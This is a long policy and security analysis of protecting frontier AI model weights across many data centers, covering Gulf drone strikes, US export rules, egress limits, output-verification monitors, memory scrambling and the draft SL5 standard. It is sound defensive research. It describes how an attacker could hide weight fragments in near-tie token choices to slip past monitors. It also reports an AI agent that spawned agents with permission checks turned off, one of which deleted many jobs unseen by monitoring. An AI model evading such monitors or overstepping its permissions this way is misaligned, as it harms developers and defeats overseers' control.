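On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against it. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

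Amazon divides its UAE region into three availability zones, groups of data centers that it keeps apart so that a failure in one does not stop the others. The strikes took two of the three offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iranian media tied the Bahrain attack to the site's support for the American military. The US military does some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including running Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks, but that does not show that any of the damaged buildings held a copy of Claude.

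The attack destroyed computing capacity, which is a threat to availability, but a drone does little to help anyone steal model weights. The copy of the weights in a chip's memory disappears when the power fails, and the developer has other copies. None of these accounts describes anyone taking data from the buildings.

Destroying part of a data center could indirectly help a thief. Firefighters, builders and new equipment have to enter the damaged hall quickly, when guards are least able to escort everyone, and workers have to remove damaged disks. Protecting against destruction also conflicts with protecting against theft, since spare copies of the weights in other places keep a service running after an attack but give thieves more targets.

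Kahn notes that data center security is mostly designed to stop people on the ground, with fences, cameras and controlled doors. An air attack can shut down a site by hitting its cooling equipment. One former White House official suggested missile defense for data centers in the region. Brookings lists underground construction, jamming and air defense as options, but doubts that they would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones. It adds that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a building's physical safety.

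### What American rules have required

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most American controls on exports of commercial technology. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to those controls. It required a license to export these weights or advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

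BIS wrote that theft was a risk even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It also accepted that American developers might need large clusters abroad and to store models there to serve foreign customers well.

Companies could apply for validated status, which let them install chips in many countries if they accepted the conditions BIS attached. The main ones were these:

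| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Where weights could go | The United States and the 18 allied places. Elsewhere, only sites that a company from those places owned or operated and that met the security conditions. China and other countries of concern were excluded |
| Training | No training of frontier models outside the United States and the 18 places. Further training of an existing model could use up to 25 percent of the original run's computation |
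| Share of computing power | At most 25 percent outside those places and 7 percent in any single country among the rest. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States |
| Buildings | No windows in server areas, patrols or alarms with a 15-minute response, and procedures to prevent seizure of chips |
| Systems | The US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud services, with a yearly check by an outside assessor |
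| Access to weights | Separate storage devices and a limit on the output of every connection. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow service, such as answering requests |
| Staff | No unescorted access for people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern |

These conditions would have blocked many ordinary thefts but fell well short of security that could resist a state. For a file the size of Kimi K3, the six-month threshold equals about 100 kilobytes per second, 40 times RAND's example of an SL4 egress limit. A 15-minute response might stop burglars but not an army. The staffing rule screened for ties to China and similar countries but did not exclude former officers of the host country's intelligence service.

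No company had to meet the rule's conditions for weights. Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Most of the rule would have become binding two days later, and its main security terms eight months later. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year after the announcement that Commerce had not taken the legal steps to rescind the rule. The rule therefore remained in the federal regulations and legally in effect.

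*BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, described the same position that summer. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Shah and Feldman are therefore right that the restrictions are effectively dead, though BIS could presumably revive them by changing its enforcement policy.

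BIS still requires licenses to send advanced chips to certain countries, and to companies with headquarters in China or other countries of concern, wherever those companies operate, but it is not enforcing the 2025 control on weights. Apart from general restrictions on prohibited users and uses, developers can mostly decide which countries receive their weights and how well the data centers there are protected.

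### The Gulf projects since May 2025

President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 produced the largest plans for American AI infrastructure abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a 1 GW first phase and a planned total of 5 GW. G42, an Emirati AI company, would lead a group of American partners. The two governments also signed a technology agreement.

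Construction has lagged behind the announcements. As late as October 26, 2026, G42 expected the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, its 1 GW cluster, to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

The legal position changed sooner. On July 10, 2026, four months after the drone strikes, BIS eased export controls on the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave the country's support for Operation Epic Fury as one reason. The full rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three kinds of recipients import advanced chips without a license:

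- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the country still needs a license. Anthropic is not on the list, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it with computing power, are.

The rule sets no conditions on model weights or building security, and no standards for guards, staff vetting or limits on outbound data. BIS will consider a new applicant's past record and ability to comply with export law, but outsiders cannot tell from the rule how well a campus in Abu Dhabi would protect a frontier model. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies adopted tougher physical security and cybersecurity under earlier authorizations, and expects those arrangements to influence what the US government asks of others.

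G42 and Core42 can keep their approval past April if they become American companies, a phrase the rule does not define, or if BIS approves their application. A change of ownership might reduce the Emirati government's influence over the operator, but the campus would still be in Abu Dhabi, subject to Emirati police, courts and intelligence services. License-free chips also make it easier for a government to run a stolen model.

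Critics of the change have focused on a different danger, that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing, according to Mattone (2026) in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an article in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*. Renting out chips does not by itself expose an American developer's weights, but the risk of exposure would be greater if Chinese customers worked in the same halls as the developer.

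Amazon has committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia, the other Gulf country with a May 2025 agreement. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the model if Washington offers similar treatment to other countries in the region.

### Allied sites and hurried domestic ones

IAPS considers data centers outside the West especially vulnerable to attack. BIS reached a similar but milder conclusion in 2025, that every export of weights adds some risk and that the amount varies by country.

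But IAPS also concluded that data centers in general are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It prefers designing security in from the start, which favors an American company that builds carefully in an allied country over one that rushes to open a site at home. In the earlier formula, an allied campus with a 0.5 percent risk of its own and a 1 percent risk from the host country adds about 1.5 percent, which is less than a domestic campus would add if haste had raised its risk to 3 percent. The foreign site is the better choice whenever haste at home adds more risk than the host country does, but there seems to be no public measurement of either.

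A developer that goes abroad to get power sooner will probably be in a hurry there too, and the host country adds its own risk. The foreign site is more secure only if the operator actually builds it to a higher standard.

Several policy proposals support carefully run sites abroad, for different reasons. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues for building AI computing power in democracies, mainly because of its effect on the global balance of power. Shah and Feldman want the United States to support secure data center hubs in other countries so that American firms have alternatives to sharing buildings with Chinese tenants.

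*America's AI Exports Program*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), recommends American-operated cloud services for countries that are not close allies and describes them as more secure than selling hardware alone. This supports American over local operation, but it does not establish that an American-operated site abroad is as safe as one at home. CNAS (2025), another think tank, favored additional secure data centers in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking America in computing power. Those safeguards might do nothing to prevent theft of weights.

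The case for an allied site is therefore good when the ally has little reason to steal the model, an experienced American company controls the machines, and the building was designed for the purpose. It is weaker in the Gulf, where the security terms are not in the public rule and a neighboring state has already attacked data centers.

A foreign data center, like any additional site, matters most to a developer approaching SL4 or SL5. Once the developer has closed the easier routes through shared software, the host country's access to buildings and staff makes up more of the remaining risk.

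### Which workloads can go abroad

A developer loses little by training in its home country, although it may have to wait longer for power. The 2025 rule restricted frontier training abroad but left inference largely unrestricted.

That line suits a policy meant to keep the ability to build frontier models in trusted countries. It is less suited to preventing theft, because a machine that answers requests needs the same finished weights that training produced. Sending a developer's best model to a foreign inference site exposes it to the host just as surely as training it there would. The value of the model matters more than the task:

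| Workload | What a thief could take | Reasonable location |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research on unreleased models | The developer's newest and most valuable weights | At home, or in a close ally if the site is demonstrably better protected |
| Serving the best public model | The same weights as at domestic inference sites | Close allies, with keys held elsewhere and protection at least equal to that at home |
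| Serving smaller or older models | Weights of less value | A wider range of countries, on separate networks with separate logins |
| Models with published weights, and ordinary cloud work | No secret frontier weights | Wherever export law and the customers' own data allow |

Much of the research on unreleased models consists of running them, so it is easy to mistake for ordinary inference. Brookings groups this research with training as a higher-risk activity. A company that sent all its inference abroad to save power at home could send its most valuable weights there too.

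## Running a model from many places at once

Inference puts finished weights in more places than any other use of a model, both at home and abroad. Every group of chips that answers requests needs its own live copy, so the number of copies grows with demand even if the developer opens no new sites. A developer with many customers can't keep its model in one place, but it can make each copy harder to read and to send out.

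### Why copies spread

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so a group of chips splits the weights and processes each request together. Each group can handle a limited number of requests at once, so when demand rises, the developer starts another group with another full copy of the weights. If each copy ran on a rack of 72 chips, a 25 MW site with about 12,000 chips would hold more than 160 copies.

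Those racks share the same doors and staff, so the later ones add little attack surface. Developers have other reasons to put copies in new buildings. Users get answers sooner when the model runs near them. Many business customers already keep their data with one cloud company and want to buy the model through the same contract, so the developer has a reason to offer it on every large cloud.

Inference copies also stay unchanged for much longer than training copies, and they run on whatever mix of chips a developer can rent. That mix can weaken their protection. Jain and colleagues point out that if a model is spread over several machines, one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for all of them.

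A training site can also, in principle, run without any outside connection, but a public service has to accept requests from strangers and send back answers. Thiergart and colleagues designed the isolated network in the draft SL5 standard only for development, training and the developer's own use of its models. They expect that once AI can automate AI research, a frontier model will earn more from that work than from customers. A developer that wants to sell access to its best model can't use this design, so it has to control what leaves each site.

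### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. The limit covers only the network, so a thief could still carry out a drive.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 TB and one site produces 10 billion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word and takes about 4 bytes as plain text, so the site sends out 40 GB a day, or about 3.7 megabits per second. In the earlier example of training across two sites, each site had to send about 6,000 times as much, even though the sites combined their work only every 24 steps.

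If the limit equals the site's normal output, a thief who replaced every answer with pieces of the weights would need 2,000 GB ÷ 40 GB a day = 50 days to send out a full copy. Customers would complain long before that. But the developer has to leave room for busy hours, and a thief could use the spare capacity without disturbing any answers. With a limit of 80 GB a day, a thief could send out the weights through the unused half in 50 days while the service ran normally.

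Suppose the developer has 100 such sites. Together they produce 1 trillion tokens a day, or 4 TB, which is twice the size of the model. The table shows how long the theft would take if an attacker could use all the normal output of the sites it controls.

| Sites the attacker controls | Normal output per day | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 GB | 50 days |
| 10 | 400 GB | 5 days |
| 100 | 4 TB | 12 hours |

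A single limit for the whole fleet would be useless, because it would have to allow the equivalent of two full copies of the model out every day. It also gets looser as the service grows, unless the model grows just as fast. Limits at each site are much tighter, and spreading the same traffic over more sites tightens them further. With 1,000 sites, each would need to send only 4 GB a day, and a thief at one of them would need 500 days to take a full copy.

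This is an exception to the general rule that more sites mean more risk, but only if the attacker is confined to one site. A bribed technician probably would be, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in software that every site runs could collect a different piece of the weights from each. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. For a 2 TB model, each server would have to send only 200 MB. Site limits therefore reduce the risk from site-specific weaknesses much more than the risk from shared ones.

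A developer could also limit the data leaving each group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a similar arrangement that would let governments check that a data center is not secretly training a large model. Its example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection that can carry text but not training updates. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. If ten groups shared the work of the 10-billion-token site, each could have a limit of 4 GB a day, and a thief would again need 500 days to get the weights out through one group.

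The arithmetic leaves out the delivery of new models. To deliver a new 2 TB model to 100 sites, a source site has to send out 200 TB, more than 13 years of the example site's normal output. The developer can encrypt these copies, but it has to make an exception to the source site's output limit or use another route, such as the couriers that the draft SL5 standard requires for transfers between weight enclaves. If the developer often releases models to many sites, such exceptions become routine.

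Commercial traffic also far exceeds RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent of the weights' size a year, or about 68 million tokens a day for this model. The example site sends out almost 150 times that.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic adopted egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and more experimental than most of the 100-plus controls Anthropic added at the time. The company had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that, even after a serious break-in, a thief would find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also saw the limits as a step toward isolated networks, in case those became necessary.

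Anthropic did not publish the values of its egress limits, so outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic above with real numbers. It is also unclear how far the limits extend to cloud partners. Anthropic required partners to adopt equivalent security controls and named nine, including login checks, audit logs and protection against insiders. The nine did not include egress limits, but the list may have been incomplete.

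Progress toward isolation has been slow. In May 2026, Anthropic said in an update to its safety roadmap that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity it lost, but it had not focused on the physical security they would need. It planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future" but did not say whether those systems would serve customers.

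### Sending out less

A developer can set a tighter egress limit by shrinking the model's answers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the text a model writes while reasoning, so that only the final answer leaves. Compression could reduce the outgoing data much further. Machines on both sides of the boundary run the same small language model to predict each next token, and the sender transmits only what the receiver needs to correct the prediction.

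Rinberg and colleagues used small models adapted to different topics to compress chatbot text without loss to about 10 percent of the size of the uncompressed tokens, or about 1.7 bits per token. The example site's output would fall from 40 GB to about 2 GB a day, and stealing the weights through that channel would take more than two and a half years. Even so, the site would send out data equal to 38 percent of the model's size each year, more than seven times RAND's limit. When the researchers also asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, the compressed result was 3 to 4 percent of the original size, but they tested this only on mathematics and programming problems.

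Their most radical method lets a small model outside the boundary put ten yes-or-no questions to a large model inside, which sends back ten bits. The small model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only the large model had solved before on easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19 percent of these when it answered its own questions, compared with 23 percent when the large model answered them. The large model could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it couldn't do for a real customer. The method keeps traffic extremely low, but customers would mostly get the small model's work.

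None of this is ready for a large service, because the small models on both sides have to make exactly the same predictions, and ordinary numerical differences between machines can garble the rest of a compressed answer. Thieves can also compress the weights. If the 2 TB file stores 16 bits per weight, a four-bit version takes up 500 GB, and stealing it from one site takes 12.5 days instead of 50. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that a thief would find useful.

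### Checking answers against the model

An attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by influencing the choice of words. Rinberg and colleagues designed a check for this. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted machine that knows the prompt, the seed and the weights can work out which token an honest server would have picked.

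In this design, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated server checks a random sample. The server processes a whole answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, which is at least three times as efficient. Even an honest answer may not match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. This can change which token is picked when two are almost tied. The check therefore accepts any token that an honest server could plausibly have picked, and flags the rest as suspicious or dangerous.

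This limits how much data a thief can hide. A point in an answer where the check would accept only one token can carry no hidden data, while a choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit. Adding up these choices gives the most data that could leave unnoticed. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this limit was below 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry, with false alarms on less than 1 percent of honestly generated tokens. That slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. The researchers estimate that a 1 TB model whose service sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days to steal instead of one. In the earlier example, an attacker who controlled all 100 sites would need 100 days instead of 12 hours.

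A patient thief is harder to detect. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that 41 to 87 percent of untampered answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so an alarm on every mismatch would produce constant false alarms. The paper's monitor instead measures how close the top tokens were to a tie. Mismatches were common when two tokens were nearly tied and very rare when one was clearly ahead, so a mismatch is stronger evidence of tampering when one token has a clear lead.

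The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer has a telling mismatch, and by 1 or slightly less if it doesn't. The researchers chose these numbers so that an honest server's score does not grow on average, which means the probability of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. They allow another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring the normal rate of mismatches, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

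The monitor caught an attacker without the seed in every one of 1,000 simulated streams of answers for all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker with the seed could confine its changes to near-ties. The monitor caught this attacker on two of the models if the leak was fast enough, but almost never on the other two. Those two were mixture-of-experts models, which, like many large models, use only part of their weights for each token. They had more natural mismatches, though four models are too few to show that the design was the cause.

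The fastest leak that the monitor nearly always missed carried 0.046 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker would need almost a year to send out 2 TB if they controlled the whole trillion-token fleet, and more than 90 years from one site. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 5,500 tokens, or about a dozen answers, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks can carry small secrets. One stolen key might decrypt a copy of the weights at a site the attacker never entered. The test streams were only 250 answers long, so longer monitoring might catch some of these leaks.

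The check would be harder for a developer with many sites. The normal rate of mismatches depends on the chips and software, so the developer would have to measure it for each combination. Anthropic, for example, runs models on four families of chips. The check also needs its own live copy of the weights, which the developer would have to protect. Text logs are small, so one well-guarded building could check answers from many sites, but a break-in there would expose the weights and disable the check. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server and the logs are secure and that the attacker has no other way to get data out.

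In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it was running a prototype of the technique on production inference to check whether answers came from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic did not say how much hidden data the prototype could rule out, or whether it covered answers produced on partners' clouds.

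### Scrambling the weights in memory

Egress limits and output checks do nothing to stop someone from reading the weights inside the building. CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, makes stolen memory contents harder to use. Standard inference software stores weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out where each part of the model belongs. CloakLM disrupts that order in three ways:

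- It fills spare capacity on the connection between the server's processor and the AI chip with harmless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.
- It loads the model's layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across random places in the chip's memory and can move them again while the model runs.

The inference software keeps a private map of where the weights are, so the model works as before. In the researchers' tests, CloakLM did not measurably slow responses when it moved the weights only occasionally. The traffic added 9 to 36 seconds to loading times for models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 to 3 seconds.

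Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. CloakLM moves memory in 2 MB pieces, so 64 MB is 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 10³⁵ ways. A thief might not have to try them all, because the numbers inside each piece remain readable and may give clues about where it belongs. The researchers tested known reconstruction methods, but none adapted to the scrambling. They describe their aim as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret.

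CloakLM also depends on the server's operating system, hypervisor and firmware being secure, because anyone who controls them can read the map. On many rented machines the provider runs some of that software, so CloakLM would not stop a dishonest administrator there. It would be more effective against another customer in the same data center or a technician who taps the hardware. Confidential computing protects against a dishonest administrator but leaves readable weights in the chip's memory, so the two protections are more useful together. CloakLM is a research prototype that adds about 300 lines of code to common inference tools, and the researchers have not shown that it works on a frontier-scale model.

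### Sealed hardware for weights

The strongest proposed protection for a live copy is a sealed module that can run the model but never reveal the weights. This is one of RAND's two options for SL5. If it worked, a bribed technician or a hostile host government would gain much less from access to the building, and each extra site would add less risk.

Protecting model weights takes more than tamper-resistant packaging. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker might extract data by combining permitted operations, even if each is harmless alone, and that current AI chips have no defense against this. One option is for the chip to check the order of operations as well as the operations themselves. Another option is to allow only a few large, fixed programs that experts have verified cannot leak data, even in combination. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate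 the developer's software.

A module has to send out answers, so it still needs an egress limit and output checks. Because every module serving a model holds the same weights, a thief needs to open only one. With thousands of modules deployed, a state would have many chances to steal one from the worst-guarded site and study it in a laboratory. Designers would therefore want a module to destroy its keys and memory when someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart describe related devices that attach a secure processor to an AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

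In November 2024, researchers estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a secure module in less than two years and add it to existing chips. It was meant to enforce rules on chip use, not specifically to hide weights. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described a secure module for weights as something to design and build. Developers opening inference sites now will have to rely on the other protections.

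## Which protections spread easily and which must be rebuilt at every site

Step 3 of the argument is that protection spreads to new sites more slowly than the sites open. Whether that is true depends on how much extra work or money each protection requires per new site. A rule that two people must approve every access to the weights takes about as much work to write for a hundred sites as for three, but a developer with a hundred sites needs a hundred teams of guards.

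### Ten controls that mostly travel well

Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists ten main protections for model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is. Anthropic had explained the same ten in April, in a report on its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic designed them to stop criminals and other non-state attackers.

| Control | What it does | What a new site requires |
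|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Makes a second employee approve access to weights | Almost nothing |
| Approved-software lists | Let staff devices run only software on the list | Almost nothing |
| Hardware security keys | Make staff log in with a physical device that fake login pages can't fool | Keys for any new staff |
| Device authorization | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that hold weights | Connecting the site to the existing check |
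| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's control | New rules for each new provider |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | Shorten the time a stolen login is useful | New settings for each new provider |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations | New settings for each new provider and an updated list of locations |
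| Egress limits | Cap how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Equipment, and a limit that suits the site's traffic |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems so that a break-in does not spread | A network layout for the site |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs in one place and looks for unusual patterns | A supply of logs from the site and its provider |

Anthropic does not publish what the controls cost, so the last column is inferred from what each one does. The first four apply to Anthropic's own staff and devices, so a new building adds almost no work. Engineers have to redo the next three for each new provider, but ten more sites with the same provider add little work. Young providers can still be a problem, because Anthropic enforces the storage rules with tools built into the cloud, and a small company may not offer an equivalent. The last three take work at every site, though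 engineers can reuse most of the design.

Some of these controls have probably spread already. The protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025 included egress limits, control over software on staff devices and two-person approval. The company had two main compute providers then and has at least six now. If it still makes no exceptions for partners, as its deputy security chief wrote in November 2025, the controls now cover its weights at four or more new providers. Outsiders can't check this. According to rud.is, Anthropic removed from the public report its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify the six, so any of the ten could have an exception at a particular provider.

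None of the ten listed controls covers walls, locks, guards or background checks. Anthropic counts physical attacks among the six categories of threat it plans for, so it presumably has other measures for them or leaves them to its providers. The ten mostly govern people who log in. A provider's technician who opens a server doesn't need a second employee's approval or a company laptop. An egress limit would slow a technician who tried to send the weights out over the network, but not one who carried a drive out of the building.

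This gap matters more as a developer adds sites. In the earlier illustration, with a 5 percent risk from shared weaknesses and a 1 percent risk at each site, a developer with 3 sites had an 8 percent chance of theft. Perfect company-wide controls that removed the shared risk would lower that to 3 percent. With 100 sites, the same controls would lower the chance only from 65 to 63 percent, while halving the risk at each site instead would lower it to 42 percent. The real contrast is a little weaker, because some company-wide controls, such as egress limits, also reduce the risk at each site. Still, the protections that are easiest to copy do the most for a developer with few sites.

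Even a central system may not cover everything it should. rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company was not logging, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, so the company found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic built that monitoring to watch AI systems, not thieves, but a similar gap could hide a theft.

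### What the draft SL5 standard asks developers to start early

Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version of their draft to measures that take years to arrange, because developers can't add them at short notice. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to construct a building or design a chip, so developers that want this option have to pay for the slow parts before they know whether they will need them.

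| Long-lead requirement | What the work grows with |
|---|---|
| Windowless, shielded rooms with alarms and double-door entrances | Buildings |
| Armored, alarmed conduits for enclave cables, and paired encryption devices between sites | Links between buildings and sites |
| Shielded racks for machines that hold weights | Racks |
| Staff vetting and monitoring | People with access |
| Supplier checks and inspection of parts | Suppliers and deliveries |
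| Security features inside AI chips | Chip designs |
| Only tested and signed software near the weights | Changes to the software |

The building rules come from ICD 705, the standard that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a shell without gaps, even where pipes and cables pass through. Shielding blocks radio signals from equipment, and special power equipment prevents an attacker from learning anything from the electricity supply. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away. A running server that holds a live copy of the weights seems closer to material in the open, so the 15-minute response in the abandoned American export rule would probably be too slow.

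Staffing grows with the number of sites. Keeping one post filled day and night takes four or five full-time employees, so the draft's rule that two fully vetted people must always be present requires about ten per site. That is about 300 people for 30 sites and 1,000 for 100 sites, not counting escorts for repair crews. A 1 GW campus needs more staff than a 25 MW building, but surely not 40 times as many.

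Vetting these people is slow. Candidates fill in a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and investigators interview them and their references. The draft would require a new screening every 13 months. A government could bribe or blackmail any of these people, so the staff who protect extra sites also add some risk. Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether companies can monitor staff closely enough in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws. A developer may therefore need to change its vetting program from state to state.

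Other costs grow with the number of machines, so putting the machines on fewer sites doesn't reduce them. The draft requires shielded racks that cut escaping signals to one ten-billionth of their original power. A 1 GW campus with 72 chips per rack needs about 6,700 of these racks, and spreading the same chips over 40 smaller buildings doesn't change that number.

Inspection work also grows with every delivery. The draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards. For AI chips, it recommends that developers test a sample to confirm that the security features work. This would reveal a fault that every chip has, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. If 100 of a campus's 480,000 chips were altered, a random test of 1,000 would have a 19 percent chance of including any of them. IAPS warns that attackers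 can also tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before installation, and that some data center components still come from China.

Chip features depend on companies that neither the developer nor the data center operator controls. Under the draft, an AI chip would have to block the server from reading the chip's protected memory, refuse unsigned software and resist physical tampering. Designers must include these features before they send a finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. Anthropic, which uses four families of chips, would need all four designers to cooperate or would have to keep its best model off some of the chips.

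Operators also have little time to design protections into their buildings. At the pace Epoch AI found for the largest data centers, a campus must start construction between mid-2025 and the end of 2027 to reach 1 GW by the end of 2028. Stargate New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion, both due to expand through 2028, are already under construction. If their designs lack shielded rooms, their operators will have to add them later.

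### The missing standard for AI data centers

IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found that builders who want strong protection have no security standard specific to AI data centers to follow.

Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from another think tank, examined whether the common general standards could fill the gap. It found them still useful as a foundation, but their authors had not designed them for AI training. The problems it identified include the following:

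- Ordinary data centers inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, huge volumes move between chips, where there is often no point at which to inspect them.
- Training systems regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which a run can restart after a failure. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the weights, and existing standards don't do enough to protect it.
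- Administrators control servers remotely through small built-in computers on a separate network. An attacker who takes over that network can spread across the cluster.
- Outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against signals that equipment gives off.

The general standards covered by the analysis include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two of the frameworks Anthropic says it tries to align its security program with. A certificate under either is weak evidence that a site could protect weights from a state. The analysis covered only training data centers with one owner and one user. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the problem to become more complicated with inference and other forms of ownership, which is where developers are expanding.

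Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate its own requirements with each provider, and a provider with three customers may receive three different lists. With a standard, the industry would do much of the design work only once. IAPS wants governments to develop one in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against advanced states. Governments could then require it in their purchases and export rules, and operators could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers.

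The Foundation for American Innovation recommended starting from the US government's existing catalog of security controls and adding what AI needs. Thiergart and colleagues published such a draft a month later, setting out only what SL5 would add to the catalog. But the draft is incomplete, and it lets a company's own security chief or site security manager certify its buildings. The task force itself asks whether that would provide meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Government inspectors would be more credible, but each new site would have to wait for them.

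### New sites as a chance to improve

Protections that workers must install at every site can still keep pace with construction. Builders install cooling equipment at every data center, and no site opens without it. If they treated shielding and secure entrances the same way, every new site would open with them, and step 3 would be false for new buildings.

Growth could improve security. As IAPS notes, security is cheaper to design in than to add later, and some features are possible only at the start. An operating site also has customers to serve, so workers can't easily clear out its halls to shield the walls. Growth keeps much of the hardware new, too. The five developers' computing power slightly more than quadrupled in 2025, so at least three-quarters of what they had at the end of the year was less than a year old. At that pace, a new security feature could cover most of a fleet within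 about a year if developers bought mainly chips that had it.

Adding secure sites does not lower a developer's risk unless it also removes the weights from its old ones. Suppose a developer has 3 old sites, each with a 1 percent risk from site-specific weaknesses, or 3 percent together. If it adds 27 new sites with a risk of 0.1 percent each, the total rises to 5.6 percent. If it then moves the weights out of the old sites, the total falls to 2.7 percent, slightly below where it started. A developer short of computing power has a strong reason to keep the weights at the old sites.

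Builders don't seem to be using the opportunity well. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a report by Lava Labs, which found that fast-moving builders often don't understand how AI data centers differ from ordinary ones. The fast networks between chips often lack encryption and good monitoring. Because AI chips are scarce, some operators settle for less suitable ones with weaker isolation between customers. These general observations don't include inspection results for named sites, so they don't show how the largest developers' campuses compare.

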